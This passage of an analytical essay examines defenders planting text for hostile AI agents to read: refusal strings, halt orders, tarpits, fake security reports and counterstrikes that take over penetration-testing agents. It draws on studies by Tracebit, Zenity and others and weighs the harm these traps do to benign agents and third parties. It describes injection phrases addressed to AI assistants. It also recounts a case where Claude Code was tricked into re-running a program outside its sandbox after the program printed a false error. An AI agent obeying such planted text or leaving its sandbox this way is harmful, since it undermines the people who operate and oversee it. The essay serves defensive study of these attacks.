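A hijacked agent first exposes whatever its container holds. In ARTEX 0.3.15, that included the API key to which model use is billed and the means to log in to the operator's console. Joensen points out that someone inside the container could read secrets, copy data out and shut the console down. Passwords the client lent for the test are also at risk.

Results from other clients' tests may be worth more. A testing firm's records describe how to break into each company it has tested, and some of those weaknesses will still be open. *Red Teaming the AI Red-team*, Pasquini and Bazyli's slides on ten popular testing systems, lists other tests' results among the things an attacker could steal. The slides trace the risk to a shared design in which the part of the agent that runs commands is in the same container as its memory, database and keys. If a defender's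 trap opens that container, the defender may receive unasked-for secrets from companies that had no part in the test or the trap.

A hijacked agent can be used to attack third parties. Pasquini and Bazyli show one being sent against a government website from the tester's own IP address, which would give the website's owner good reason to blame the testing firm.

The client also loses a valid test if the agent reports a decoy's flaws and misses the real ones, as with AgentSnare. Tracebit's fake security report could have the same effect if a tester mistook it for an earlier firm's work. After a counterstrike, the client can't rely on the findings either, because whoever controlled the agent could have altered them. Pasquini and Bazyli tell designers to treat all output from the part of the agent that runs commands as malicious, and a client who learns of a strike would be wise to treat the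 report the same way.

All the compromises described above happened in researchers' tests, so they show what a testing firm could lose but not how often such losses happen.

### Whether a sandbox is enough

Testers can reply that anyone who points an agent at hostile systems should isolate it first. This is a strong argument, because a tester may just as easily meet a trap that a criminal planted. Pasquini and Bazyli assume that a target will take over the part of the agent that runs commands, and try to limit the damage. Their design keeps the planning model, its memory and its keys outside the container where commands run, and rebuilds that container for every test. A person approves anything that passes from the container into the agent's long-term memory. Joensen says that several open-source tools already isolate their agents properly, and gives the example of Strix, which a criminal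 has also used.

Rebuilding the container for each test matters more when a firm has more clients. Suppose one client network in 100 contains a trap that works, and a firm performs 40 tests a year. Its chance of hitting at least one trap in a year is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. If the firm rebuilds the container each time, a successful trap exposes one client's test. If the defender's access survives between tests, it also exposes every later client until someone notices.

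Port scanning, a routine first step, makes isolation harder because it needs special privileges, and tools that give those privileges to the whole container make it easier for hostile code to escape. The slides recommend a separate component that can only scan. They also show a program that fooled Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can run individual commands in a sandbox. When the program detected the sandbox, it printed a false error blaming the sandbox, and the agent ran the program again outside it.

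A sandbox also can't protect anything the test requires inside it. An agent that must log in to the client's application, for example, needs access to the client's password. Isolation can protect the tester's own machine and keep one client's trap away from other clients' data, but it can't stop an agent from reporting false information as true.

Agreeing on the decoys beforehand deals with that problem better. A client that gives the testers a list of its traps keeps their agents safe, but it can no longer learn whether its staff would notice an intruder. It could instead tell one person on its own side about the test and the traps, and have that person switch the traps to alert-only mode while the test runs. The client could still see whether its staff react to the alarms, and no hostile code would reach the contractor. This works only for traps that the client controls, and a supplier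 or hosting company may have planted others.

### When a test reaches a third party's trap

Testing agents can unintentionally attack systems outside the agreed scope. According to Joensen, this usually happens when a company's domain name records include an old entry that now points to another company's server. If the client has approved every name under its domain, the agent finds the entry, mistakes the server for the client's and attacks it. Joensen used the same weakness to make ARTEX attack itself, by pointing a name under his own domain at the machine running the agent. He concludes that ARTEX is too immature for tests with rules of engagement.

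According to The Hacker News, a code review by Café Security Research found that ARTEX enforces its scope setting on its own records but not on the commands its agents run, so the setting does little to keep them within scope. Pasquini and Bazyli propose a checkpoint outside the agent that blocks all traffic except to approved targets. They also advise designers never to let a language model decide when to enforce a rule.

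Such a checkpoint would probably have stopped Joensen's counterstrike, which required the agent to contact separate servers. It would not stop a trap that listens on the approved target itself. If it approved targets by name, it would also let the stale entry through, because the name belongs to the client. A list of IP addresses that the client has checked just before the test would catch that mistake.

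Suppose the check fails, and the other company has installed a trap like ArtexPot. Its owner sees a real attack by an unauthorized agent. The trap then opens the testing firm's container, and the first client's passwords and findings go to a company it may never have heard of. The testing firm made the mistake and has a duty to contain the damage, but a client that approved the test's scope in good faith is also harmed. If the trap had only raised an alert, its owner could have traced the address and called the firm.

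## Tracebit's refusal strings and a company's own agents

A company's own agents are the innocent agents most likely to read a trap inside its private cloud account. They include coding assistants, maintenance agents and the tools its security staff use. Tracebit sells traps, known as canaries, for such accounts. In July 2026, it reported that a single refusal string in a canary stopped most attacks by agents running on five leading models.

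### The July 2026 study

Tracebit set up an account on Amazon's cloud platform, Amazon Web Services (AWS), with about 300 resources such as storage, databases and servers. It named and configured them like a company's live systems and left in mistakes that opened ten routes of attack. Tracebit ran agents on two American models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and three Chinese ones, Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek 4 Pro and GLM 5.2. Each agent began with the access keys of a low-privileged user. Tracebit prompted each agent to act as a red teamer, a tester who plays the attacker, and to explore everything, act stealthily where possible and have as much impact as it could without destroying anything.

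In the baseline runs, the account contained no decoys. In the other runs, Tracebit added one fake entry, with a refusal string as its value, to Secrets Manager, the AWS service where companies store passwords and keys. The prompt did not mention the decoy. An agent that read the entry triggered an alert and added the string to its own context. Tracebit scored 152 runs in total.

| Outcome | Runs without a decoy | Runs with the refusal string |
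|---|---|---|
| Full admin access, all five models | 57% | 5% |
| Full admin access and a lasting foothold, all five models | 36% | 1% |
| At least one attack route completed, all five models | 91% | 15% |
| Full admin access, Opus 4.8 | 93% | 0% |
| Full admin access, GLM 5.2 | 64% | 6% |
| At least one attack route completed, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90% | 0% |
| At least one attack route completed, DeepSeek 4 Pro | 100% | 13% |
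| At least one attack route completed, Kimi K2.6 | 80% | 22% |

The strings that worked on Opus and Gemini mentioned dangerous biological topics. For the Chinese models, which Tracebit accessed through Chinese providers, the best strings mentioned politically sensitive subjects in Chinese. Adding standard injection phrases, such as an urgent note addressed to any AI assistant, often made the strings more effective.

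The effect is large, but the sample for each model is small. An even split of the runs would give about 15 per model in each condition. If Opus still had an 18% chance of gaining admin access with the string in place, it would fail all 15 times in about 1 in 20 such experiments (0.82¹⁵ ≈ 0.05). The study also didn't include runs with an ordinary canary and no string, so it can't separate the effect of the string from the effect of finding a decoy. Finding a decoy may have an effect of its own. *New Features*, by Tracebit's chief executive (Smith, 2026), reports that in earlier tests, telling agents that they might face deception cut full compromises from 20% of runs to 3%. The decoy alone probably doesn't explain most of the fall in admin access, though, because agents in those tests generally kept attacking after they touched a canary.

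### How Tracebit chose the strings

A string that stops a model in a short exchange usually fails in the middle of an attack, when the prompt already contains tens of thousands of other tokens. To test many candidates cheaply under realistic conditions, Tracebit built a program that ran an agent in a small simulated AWS environment. The program gave the agent routine DevOps tasks (work such as running and maintaining software) that would lead it to the strings. Tracebit discarded most candidates and tested only the best in the full account.

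So every string had to stop an agent that was doing ordinary work before Tracebit tried it on an attacker. The screening is evidence of what happens to a benign agent once it reads the text, but not of how often one would find the text, because Tracebit picked tasks that led to it. The 152 scored runs in the main study were all attacks. Tracebit used routine developer tasks only for the screening, although The Indian Express describes the agents in the main study as doing them.

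The subject of the string doesn't help a model tell an intruder from a company's own agent either. Tracebit mostly avoided strings about hacking, reasoning that an agent that reaches the decoy has already shown it will do such work. A string about biology triggers a safeguard unrelated to the agent's task, so it works equally well on an intruder and on an assistant tidying up old passwords. Opus stopped even though Anthropic had granted Tracebit an exception for cyber work, so a company's security team with the same kind of exception should expect its own agent to stop too.

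Tracebit did not publish a rate of harm to legitimate agents, though it had most of what it needed to measure one. It could have assigned agents a few weeks of normal maintenance in the 300-resource account and counted how many read the decoy. The attackers in its study worked under much the same instructions as a hired tester.

The harm from a stop depends on what the agent was doing. For example, a maintenance agent might be replacing a company's passwords, reading each old entry before writing the new one. If it reads the decoy halfway down the list and stops, some services will have new passwords and others old ones, and an application that depends on both kinds of service may fail. Tracebit's attackers also finished some lesser steps before they reached the string, but they had instructions not to destroy anything, so the tests don't show what interrupted maintenance can break.

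The person running the agent may not understand why it failed. In Tracebit's illustration of a DeepSeek run, the agent fetches the decoy and the provider returns the error "Content Exists Risk". An engineer couldn't tell from this message that a planted string caused the failure. The security team gets an alert at the same moment and can explain the failure if someone connects the two events. This is an advantage over traps that harm outsiders, because the company that planted the text both suffers the harm and can see it.

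### Aiming strings at models the company does not use

Tracebit's FAQ covers whether the strings would stop a customer's own use of AI. One of its two replies is that customers can choose which models the strings affect. For example, a company that uses OpenAI or Anthropic models, and trusts their guardrails to tell benign from malicious activity, could plant only strings that work on other models.

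Aiming would protect many of the company's agents, but a company that uses Claude would have to give up the study's best result by leaving out the biological strings that stopped Opus, one of the two strongest attackers. A company that uses Gemini would have to leave them out too, because they also stopped Gemini. Intruders do use Claude. Tracebit cites a June 2026 report by Anthropic that attackers were using its models as weapons through Claude Code, and Smith mentions an espionage campaign in which Claude Code did 80–90% of the tactical work.

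The company also has to know which models its people use. Smith writes that security teams keep asking Tracebit which AI agents are operating in their environment, which suggests that many don't know. A contractor may bring an agent that runs on DeepSeek because it is cheap, and a software supplier may change the model behind its product without telling customers. A Chinese company that uses Chinese models would have to leave out the political strings.

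The published figures pair each kind of string with the models it suits. Targeting one model also requires that the string not affect others, but the study doesn't report how often a string for DeepSeek affects Claude. The subject of such a string may well be harmless to Claude, but the injection phrases around it are more general. An urgent note telling an agent to ignore what came before could disrupt any model that treats it as genuine.

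Whether a string stops a model also depends on where the model runs. Tracebit's *Context Bombs Against Abliterated AI Models* (2026) explains that the July strings were meant to trigger the checks that a provider runs on text going into and out of its models. A copy of a model that someone downloads and runs independently doesn't come with these checks, although it keeps any refusals it learned in training. A string that would stop GLM at a Chinese provider may therefore not stop GLM on a company's or an attacker's own servers.

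Tracebit found this limit when it tested the original Qwen3.8-27B, a model that anyone can download, and an "abliterated" version, whose weights another company had altered to make refusals less likely. Both versions continued past the original strings, so the failure doesn't show that abliteration defeated them. Tracebit then wrote a payload instructing the agent to halt, and in initial tests it stopped both versions without triggering a safety refusal.

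The new payload, an order to halt, makes it harder to stop an attacker's agents without also stopping the company's own. With a refusal string, a defender can look for subjects that one provider forbids and another doesn't, but an order to halt can stop any agent that obeys it. Companies would have to test the order against each model they use, and again after updates, because some models may recognize it as a trick and others may not.

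Schneier says attackers will increasingly run models without guardrails, but in the same tests a model with its refusals removed did worse. Across 82 runs, the original Qwen gained admin access 20.5% of the time and the abliterated version, which had its refusals removed, 2.3%. Tracebit warns that the setups differed in other ways, so abliteration may not be the cause. But if removing refusals does weaken an attacker, some criminals will keep using ordinary models, and refusal strings will remain useful for longer.

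### Which agents read a decoy secret

Tracebit also defends the placement of the strings, arguing that a malicious agent is more likely to go through every secret than one that is troubleshooting a problem and needs a particular entry. This holds for the troubleshooting agent it describes, since an assistant fixing a broken database connection has the name of the relevant password and no reason to open the others.

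Other legitimate agents have broader tasks. An inventory agent lists everything in an account, but listing secrets in AWS returns their names and descriptions, not their values, so the agent can finish its work without reading the string. Tracebit also suggests planting strings in environment variables and DNS records, the public directory entries that link names to servers. These are riskier places, because an agent that documents a company's servers would normally read both.

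A backup agent does fetch values, but if it runs a script that copies the secrets from one store to another, the values may never enter the model's prompt, and the string then has no effect. If the harness returns the script's output to the model, the string goes in with it. Tracebit stores its strings in base64, a simple encoding that turns text into letters and digits. A model has to decode the string before the words can affect it, and an agent that is only copying has little reason to do so. In early testing, however, the encoded strings triggered models in about 90% of cases.

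An audit agent is the hardest case for Tracebit's argument. If a company asks an agent to find weak passwords, duplicates and entries that nobody recognises, the agent has to open every secret and should decode any odd-looking value, so it behaves the same way as the attacker. In Tracebit's illustration, one of 21 secrets is a decoy. An agent that opens all 21 is certain to find the decoy, whether the company or an attacker sent the agent.

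An incident-response agent may encounter the string after the attack. AWS's standard activity log records that someone read a secret but leaves out the value, so an agent that reads only this log won't encounter the string. But the string can also be in other evidence, such as a file where the intruder's agent saved the stolen secrets or a recording of everything the agent printed during its session. A responder may also open the decoy to see what the intruder took.

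A restart doesn't necessarily help, because the agent still has to examine the evidence that stopped it. If it loads the file again, it stops again. In Tracebit's earlier tests, the best models took a critical action after about 14 minutes on average, and canaries gave defenders a head start of roughly eight minutes. If a response agent fails during those eight minutes, defenders lose some of that head start. The delay matters less if the string has already stopped the intruder, but the responder can't count on that if the intruder is a person or runs a model that ignores the string.

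Base64 encoding makes such a failure harder to diagnose. Smith presents it as a way to avoid alarming a colleague who finds the canary. But that colleague sees only meaningless characters and may not suspect them when the agent stops. Searching the logs for the plain-text string would also miss the encoded version.

### The share of struck agents that are benign

Placement matters because benign agents usually far outnumber hostile ones. Let B be the number of benign agents that work in or around a system during some period, and b the chance that any one of them reads the string. Let H and h be the same quantities for hostile agents. If every agent that reads the string stops, the share of stopped agents that are benign is

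B·b / (B·b + H·h)

The next two examples use invented numbers. In the first, a company keeps a canary in a private account where 200 benign agents work, and each has a 0.5% chance of reading it during the year. Two hostile agents get in, and each has a 90% chance of reading it. On average the string stops 200 × 0.005 = 1 benign agent and 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 hostile ones, so benign agents make up 1 ÷ 2.8, or about 36%, of those stopped.

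In the second example, the defender puts the string on a public web page that 10,000 benign agents and 10 hostile agents visit. Anyone who opens the page gets the text, so both kinds of agent have the same 90% chance of reading it. The string stops 9,000 benign agents and 9 hostile ones, so 99.9% of the agents it stops are benign. Because b and h are equal, they cancel out, and this share equals the benign share of all visitors. To get back to 36%, the defender would have to cut each benign agent's chance of reading the string to one in 2,000 while leaving the hostile agents' chance at 90%.

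The 90% for hostile agents in the private account is plausible. According to Smith, 95.9% of the agents that gained admin access in Tracebit's June tests touched a canary before their first critical action. The 0.5% for benign agents has no such support, and the result depends heavily on it. If one of the 200 benign agents is an auditor that opens every secret, the expected number of benign stops rises from 1 to about 2, and their share of all stops rises to 53%. If the 0.5% is a monthly chance instead of a yearly one, each agent's chance over the year is 1 − 0.995¹², or about 6%, which gives nearly 12 benign stops and a share of 87%.

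Aiming the string can lower the share. If the string works on only a tenth of the company's agents in the first example but on both intruders, benign stops fall to 0.1 on average and the share to 5%. If it still works on a tenth of the company's agents but on only half of the hostile ones, the share is 10%. An aimed string can therefore be less effective overall and still do proportionately less harm to the company's own work.

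The benign share doesn't measure total harm. In a year without an intruder, one stopped assistant makes the benign share 100%, but the company has lost only one session. Many security managers would accept that loss each year for a good chance of stopping two break-ins. The public page, by contrast, stops a thousand strangers' agents for every hostile one, and the strangers don't benefit.

### Teaching approved agents to avoid canaries

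Tracebit's other statements suggest that coding agents read decoys more often than its reply about troubleshooting implies. Four days after Tracebit published the study, Smith announced the strings as an optional product feature and wrote in the same post that coding agents on engineers' laptops "read everything they can reach, including canaries". Tracebit's *How do I detect an AI agent or MCP client connecting somewhere it shouldn't?* (2026) says that a company's approved coding agents "will trip one eventually". (MCP is a standard for connecting agents to tools.) Neither page says how often this happens, and both may overstate the problem because they promote a feature that deals with it.

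The feature, AI Posture, lets a company register the coding agents it has approved. At launch it supported Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Tracebit then marks each alert that involves AI as coming from an approved or an unapproved agent. It also configures the approved agents to avoid canaries. If this works, it lowers b for the agents that read the most.

It leaves out every agent that the company hasn't registered, including a consultant's assistant and a tool that one department bought on its own. Smith writes that an alert marked as unapproved means either an unapproved tool or an attacker. The label therefore shows whether someone registered the agent, but staff still have to find out what the agent was doing, and by then the string has already stopped it.

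The instruction to avoid canaries can also help an intruder. An agent can follow it only if it can recognise a canary, and if its configuration contains a list or naming pattern for them, someone who takes over an engineer's laptop can read that list or pattern there. A company could instead deny the agent's account permission to open the decoy, so that the agent never receives the refusal string. But an attacker using that account's stolen credentials wouldn't receive it either.

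A company can also have its harnesses remove the strings, encoded or not, from whatever its agents read, since Tracebit publishes them on GitHub and the company knows which ones it has planted. Criminals can do the same. A commenter on Schneier's post predicted that attackers would notice the stopped runs, check their logs and add filters. A criminal group that loses a valuable attack has a strong reason to add them, while the owner of an office assistant that failed once may never find out why.

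### The October 2026 study

In October, Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) extended the name "context bomb" from refusal strings to nine other traps, which mostly waste an agent's time or mislead it. One hides data behind several stages of encryption that the agent can crack, and another offers a slow data recovery service. A third, called Grandstanding, tries to persuade the agent to reveal its access and intentions. The fake security report is also one of the nine.

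Tracebit ran 773 assessments on seven models (Claude Opus, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Cyber, GLM, Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek), with about ten runs per model in each condition. Every agent started with few privileges and had two hours. This time the baseline account contained ordinary canaries, so the comparison isolates the effect of the added traps much better than the July design did. Tracebit also excluded runs that ended in a refusal or a provider's block, so the results don't depend on safety refusals.

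Agents reached at least one of nine objectives, such as reading protected data or gaining privileges, in 70 of 71 baseline runs and in 13 of 70 runs with all nine traps in place. The average number of objectives per run fell from 2.48 to 0.23. For the six models with complete cost records, model spending per objective rose from $1.33 to $31.10.

Targeting particular models does less to protect a company's own agents from these traps. The traps rely on plausible documents and services, which fooled American and Chinese models alike, so a company can't exempt its agents by choosing a different forbidden subject. A benign agent caught in one gets no error message and keeps working, so its owner sees a task that is taking a long time.

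With all the traps, Astra ran for 81 minutes instead of 9, and its average bill rose from $5.55 to $21.77. A company could easily absorb the extra $16 per run. The lost 72 minutes would matter more if the agent were investigating a break-in, and such an agent might well try to open an encrypted archive that looks like stolen data. Staged encryption alone increased GLM's average time to a first objective from 4.0 minutes to 31.2, although GLM still reached one in all ten runs. The tests also had a two-hour limit, and an agent without one could lose more time and money.

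### The fake report and an honest auditor

The fake report was the most effective trap against several models and is probably the most dangerous one for honest readers. It looks like the results of an earlier penetration test and labels real targets as canaries. With the report as the only trap, the number of runs in which GPT-5.6 Cyber, Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek reached an objective fell from 39 of 40 to 2 of 40. Some agents believed the warnings and stopped early, leaving real weaknesses untouched.

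An auditor looks for the same weaknesses to get them fixed. Suppose a company hires an accounting firm to check its cloud security, and the firm's agent reads the fake report first. Auditors normally read earlier test reports to check whether the company fixed what the last testers found. The agent reads in the fake report that a badly protected database is a decoy, leaves it out, and reports no serious problems. The weakness stays open, and the company now has an audit that appears to rule it out.

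Such mistakes could be less common than in Tracebit's tests. An intruder avoids canaries because they raise alarms, while an auditor has permission to be there and can ask the staff whether the database is a decoy. An auditor's agent may also have instructions to test everything on a list, regardless of other documents. Tracebit didn't test this with auditors, but 2 successes in 40 is a very large effect, and even a fraction of it would make an audit unreliable.

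Placement protects benign agents less here than it does with a decoy secret, because few people have reason to open an unfamiliar password, but people search for security reports by name. In another invented example, five benign agents do audit or compliance work and each has a 50% chance of reading the report, while two hostile agents each have a 90% chance. On average, 2.5 benign agents and 1.8 hostile ones read it, so 58% of the readers are benign, even though the company has far fewer benign agents than the 200 in the earlier example.

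The false labels can also spread beyond the audit. An assistant that keeps the company's list of systems might copy the labels into it. Staff who believe a database is a decoy may put off its security updates, leave it out of the backups, or delete it when they clear out old traps. The person who planted the report may have left the company by the time someone notices the mistake.

AI Posture could make the problem worse because it configures approved agents to avoid canaries, and the report falsely labels real systems as canaries. An agent that follows both would avoid the systems it most needs to check. It can detect the contradiction if its configuration includes a reliable list of the decoys to compare with the report, but not if it has only a general instruction to avoid anything that looks like a canary.

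According to Tracebit, Astra, the strongest attacker in the study, reached objectives sooner with the report than without it. This may be because the report names real targets, which is useful to a reader who doesn't believe its warnings. Tracebit also says that more capable models are harder to deceive. A well-equipped intruder could therefore see through a report that still misleads an auditor who uses a cheaper model.

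A company that plants such a report can protect its auditors by keeping a register of false documents outside the cloud account and showing it to them before they start. The auditors should also ask the person who keeps the register about any finding that depends on a "canary" label. The company has to warn auditors in advance because one misled by the report has no reason to ask about it, whereas a refusal string leaves an error and an alert that staff can trace afterward.

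## Strix on a hijacked server, an attack launched from a victim's machine

When a company plants traps inside its own cloud account, its mistakes mostly harm the company itself. But an online shop that plants them on a public server can harm people who never sent an agent anywhere, because attackers often work through other people's computers and accounts. In March 2026, the security company Zenity recorded an attempt of this kind. Its *Proof Over Prediction* describes an attacker who configured Strix, an open-source penetration-testing agent, "to run on the hijacked infrastructure" and attack a French shopping website.

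According to the full report by Zenity's research team, the attacker wanted the hijacked server, which was one of Zenity's decoys, only for its language model. The agent ran on another machine, and Zenity has not said who owned it. The case therefore doesn't document an attack launched from a victim's machine, although an attacker could launch one that way. A counterstrike by the website would have hit the machine running the agent, not the hijacked server.

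### What the decoy recorded

Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* (2026) reports that between March and May 2026, three operators tried to use the company's decoys as the model behind their hacking tools. None of them needed to exploit a software flaw. Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own computer, doesn't require a password. By default it accepts requests only from the same machine, but people often change that setting to accept requests from anywhere. LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests on to many model providers, accepts outside connections by default and doesn't check for a key unless its owner sets one.

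On 20 March, someone at a single IP address sent an Ollama decoy a 140,000-character prompt containing Strix's full instructions. The sender then directed the agent at a well-established French auction site. Repeated retry commands suggested that a person was steering it. Zenity's sensors blocked the attack before it finished.

The prompt included orders never to ask permission and to work through at least 2,000 steps. The attacker probably didn't choose that figure, since the University of Nebraska at Omaha's *Strix Review* quotes the same demand from the tool's own prompt for deep scans. Zenity lists a sentence granting the agent full authorization among the phrases that identify Strix, so a hired tester's session would probably contain it too. The use of a stranger's server is better evidence of bad intent, since a hired tester would be unlikely to send a client's weaknesses through one.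 But the capture isn't enough to establish whether the operator had the auction site's permission.

Strix's documentation shows why the agent must have been running on a machine other than the decoy. The user sets the model server's address separately from the Docker container where the agent's commands run. The model server only returns structured requests for tools, such as a port scan, and Strix runs those tools on its own side. If the server returns a request as ordinary text, Strix has nothing to execute. The decoy could therefore only have supplied decisions about which tools to run, and any scan of the auction site would have started from the agent's machine.

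The other two captures show the same division. One operator connected a desktop chat program to an Ollama decoy and sent it the 150 tools of HexStrike AI, an open-source attack framework, without naming a target. Another pointed OpenAI's Codex at a LiteLLM decoy that accepted a placeholder key. The operator gave it a persona with "maximum legal and administrative authorization" for reverse-engineering websites.

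### How far one company's sensors generalize

These captures show that people try to use strangers' models for hacking, but they can't show how often. Zenity Labs' *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* describes decoys spread across several cloud providers and regions, which helps to separate internet-wide scanning from targeted attacks, but it doesn't give the number of decoys. Zenity counted nearly 10,000 attack attempts, but one campaign of more than 20 IP addresses produced almost 3,000 of them, so the total is a poor guide to the number of attackers. The three events described in detail all happened on 19 and 20 March.

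Decoys that look like open model servers also attract only some attackers, because those who pay for a model, run one at home or use a stolen key have no reason to contact them. Zenity builds its product's detection rules from these findings, so it has a commercial interest in the threat looking common.

Other evidence suggests that some attackers use other people's machines, but that they don't have to. Sysdig, another security company, describes an attacker who connected a hacking tool to an Ollama server with no password, and remarks that such a server "imposes no quota and no invoice". By contrast, UT Austin's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* (2026) summarises an investigation by Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, into an operator who apparently ran an agent on his own setup. The agent used a DeepSeek model to attempt more than 460 targets and compromised none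 on its own.

Many open servers would also be unsuitable for Strix, so the number of exposed servers is a poor guide to how many could run such an attack. Strix's documentation advises Ollama users to allow prompts of at least 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, because shorter limits cut off the tool descriptions. At the usual four characters per token, the captured prompt is about 35,000 tokens before the agent has done anything. The documentation also says that most models people run locally do badly at this kind of work.

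### Four places a third party can stand

An agent's operator needs a network address to attack from, a machine to run commands on, a machine to run the model and, if the model is commercial, an account to pay for it. Each can belong to someone who knows nothing about the attack.

A network relay, such as a hijacked home router, passes traffic between the agent and its target. Planted text has no effect on the relay because no model there reads it. But the target's logs show the relay's address, and a defender who retaliates against that address hits the household that owns the router. A counterstrike delivered by prompt injection runs its code where the agent runs. The connection that code opens may go through the relay, or it may bypass the relay and expose the agent's real location.

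Of the four, only the execution host is hit by the counterstrike. Strix needs several gigabytes of memory and disk space, so a hijacked router could relay its traffic but probably couldn't run it. A hijacked web server might be able to run it. Neither Zenity Labs nor Sysdig documents an agent running on a victim's computer. The next section covers the closest case, the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026, which involved a third party's code service.

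A hijacked model endpoint receives everything the agent reads, including whatever a defender planted, because the client resends the whole conversation with every call. The model may write the command that sets off a counterstrike, but it doesn't run the command, and the defender's code never reaches the endpoint. A tarpit uses up the endpoint's computing power. If the owner runs the model on Ollama, this wastes electricity and ties up the machine. A LiteLLM gateway usually forwards requests to commercial providers, which bill the owner.

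The owner of a stolen model account receives that invoice even if none of their machines were involved. The largest attack campaign Zenity has published was an attempt to steal such accounts. The attackers abused LiteLLM's connection-testing feature, trying to make the gateway connect to their servers and hand over its master key and model provider credentials. One success would have given them every provider account connected to that gateway. All of Zenity's evidence comes from decoys, so it shows that attackers want these keys but not how many real companies have lost them.

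An attacker can also switch to someone else's model access in the middle of a job. Zenity found a group running five sub-agents whose error logs showed that it used a decoy as its backup source of model access after its paid credits ran out. The same tarpit could cost the attacker money at first and then, after such a switch, cost a stranger money.

The table gives the effect of each kind of counter-injection on a third party in each position.

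| Third party | Refusal string | Tarpit | False information | Counterstrike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network relay | None | Extra traffic | None | May carry the connection back to the defender |
| Execution host | The agent on it stops | Some processor time and bandwidth | May store false results | The defender enters it |
| Model endpoint | The machine becomes idle | Supplies the computing | Processes the text | Writes the command but doesn't run it |
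| Model account | The provider may blame the owner | Receives the bill | Pays for any wasted steps | Pays for a few steps |

A refusal string usually helps people whose property has been hijacked, because it ends the abuse. The exception is a stolen account, where Tracebit's biological strings would reach the provider under the victim's key. In the Unit 42 case, OpenAI refused the operator's requests and eventually disabled a linked account. If a provider responded to a stolen key in the same way, it would stop the thief but also cut off the owner's products until the owner explained what had happened.

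Defenders can also end up with other people's API keys. AgentTrap's counterattack prompts the agent to reveal its API key, which the attacker may have stolen from a third party. The defender could help the victim by reporting the key to the provider, but using it to look around the account would be a second intrusion.

### A shop with two traps

Suppose a furniture shop has installed a decoy like Mantis, with a counterstrike and a tarpit. An attacker has broken into a dental clinic's web server and runs Strix on it. Strix's traffic to the shop passes through a household's hijacked router, and its model runs on a university laboratory's open Ollama server.

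Strix exploits the decoy, reads the planted next step, then downloads and runs the shop's file. This gives the shop a remote connection to the clinic's server, although the shop's logs may show only the household's address. The shop has entered only the clinic's computer. The laboratory's server has generated a few commands, and the router has passed along some data.

How much the shop can reach depends on the agent. Strix's *Sandbox Tools* confirms that the agent's tools run inside a Docker container based on Kali Linux, a system made for penetration testing. A guide to Strix hosted on Mintlify adds that the container shares one folder with the host, has internet access and lets its user gain administrator rights inside it. The shop would see the attacker's results, perhaps including weaknesses in other companies' systems, but not the clinic's patient files unless it broke out of the container.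 With a less isolated agent, such as most of those that Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues audited, the shop could have ended up in the same environment as those files.

The shop still wouldn't know whose model the attacker was using, because Strix keeps its model settings in a file in the user's home directory, outside the container. The laboratory's server receives the shop's name and the full list of tools in plain text, but its logs record only an address for the agent's machine, which might belong to another relay.

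If the shop deletes the container, the attacker loses that session and any results stored only there. The attacker can start another session, because the weakness that let them into the clinic's server is still open.

Now suppose the agent enters the tarpit instead. Strix summarises old parts of the conversation to save space, so assume that the prompt levels off at 100,000 tokens. If the agent obeys its instruction to take at least 2,000 steps, the model processes

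2,000 × 100,000 = 200 million tokens.

If the laboratory's server processed 2,000 tokens a second, a speed invented for this example, the trap would occupy it for about 28 hours while the laboratory's researchers waited. Software that reuses text it has already processed would shorten this considerably. The attacker pays nothing for the computing time and can move to another open server. Zenity found that one operator's files included a scanner for listing publicly reachable LiteLLM gateways, so an attacker may find a replacement quickly.

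If the attacker uses a stolen account instead of the laboratory's server, the account's owner pays for the tokens the same trap consumes. At a hypothetical price of $1 per million tokens, a small design firm whose account was stolen would pay $200. The University of Nebraska at Omaha team puts the cost of a typical deep scan at $10 to $20, and that of a large application at more than $50. Discounts for repeated text would reduce the $200, and a spending limit at the provider would cap it, although reaching the limit might stop the firm's own software from working.

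An attacker who pays for the model can cap the loss more easily. Strix lets its user set a maximum budget and a maximum number of turns, and someone spending their own money has good reason to set them. A $20 budget limits the attacker's loss from the tarpit to $20. Hired testers can protect themselves the same way. A thief has little reason to set a limit, so victims of theft are likely to get the largest bills.

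The tarpit still delays the attack on the shop, which gives its staff hours to respond to the alert. But an attacker who works through hundreds of targets, as the operator in the Unit 42 case did, can let one session stall while others continue. A tarpit meant to make attacks expensive is much less useful when the attacker uses stolen access.

### Whether the owner would want the strike

The clinic doesn't know that someone is attacking shops from its server. It would probably want the attack stopped if the shop could ask, and an email from the shop might sit unread while the attacker breaks into ten more companies. This is a serious argument for the counterstrike, and it is strongest if the shop only ends the agent's process.

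But the shop can protect itself without entering the clinic's server, by dropping the connection and fixing the weakness the agent was looking for. The strike adds protection only for the attacker's other targets, and only until the attacker restarts. To remove the attacker for good, the shop would have to find and close their way in on a server it has never seen. A mistake there could take the clinic's appointment system offline. The clinic's investigators would also have to work out which of two intruders did what.

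The argument also holds only if the shop knows it has reached a hijacked server, but an automatic trap fires just as readily on an authorized tester's laptop. A later section covers whether an owner's probable agreement counts as legal consent, but in practice the shop is guessing both who the owner is and what they would want.

Planted text that only stops the agent, such as a refusal string or an order to halt, gives the clinic most of what it would want. It ends the session without running any of the shop's code on the clinic's server, and it frees the laboratory's machine too. It works on fewer models than a good counterstrike does, and the attacker can restart as easily as after a counterstrike, which is the main weakness of both.

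Reporting the attack is slower, but the effect can last longer. The shop can look up which internet provider or hosting company controls the address in its logs and tell it the time and nature of the attack. The provider knows its customer and can disconnect the machine or ask the customer to clean it, which the attacker can't undo by restarting an agent. In the example, the report leads to the household with the hijacked router, and the clinic isn't notified. The report is still useful to the household, because its router does need repair. The provider may also ignore the report or take days to act.

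The shop can sometimes find the clinic without breaking in. In Mantis's design, the agent downloads a file before running it, and the download reveals the address that requested it. If the file does nothing, the shop learns the address without running any of its own code on the clinic's server. This fails if the agent sends all its traffic through the relay. Running code on the server might reveal more in that case. Requests can also contain details that identify the operator. The Codex user in Zenity's third capture sent a GitHub username and project name in the headers of each request, and Zenity Labs traced them to an account that probably belonged to the operator, without touching the operator's machine.

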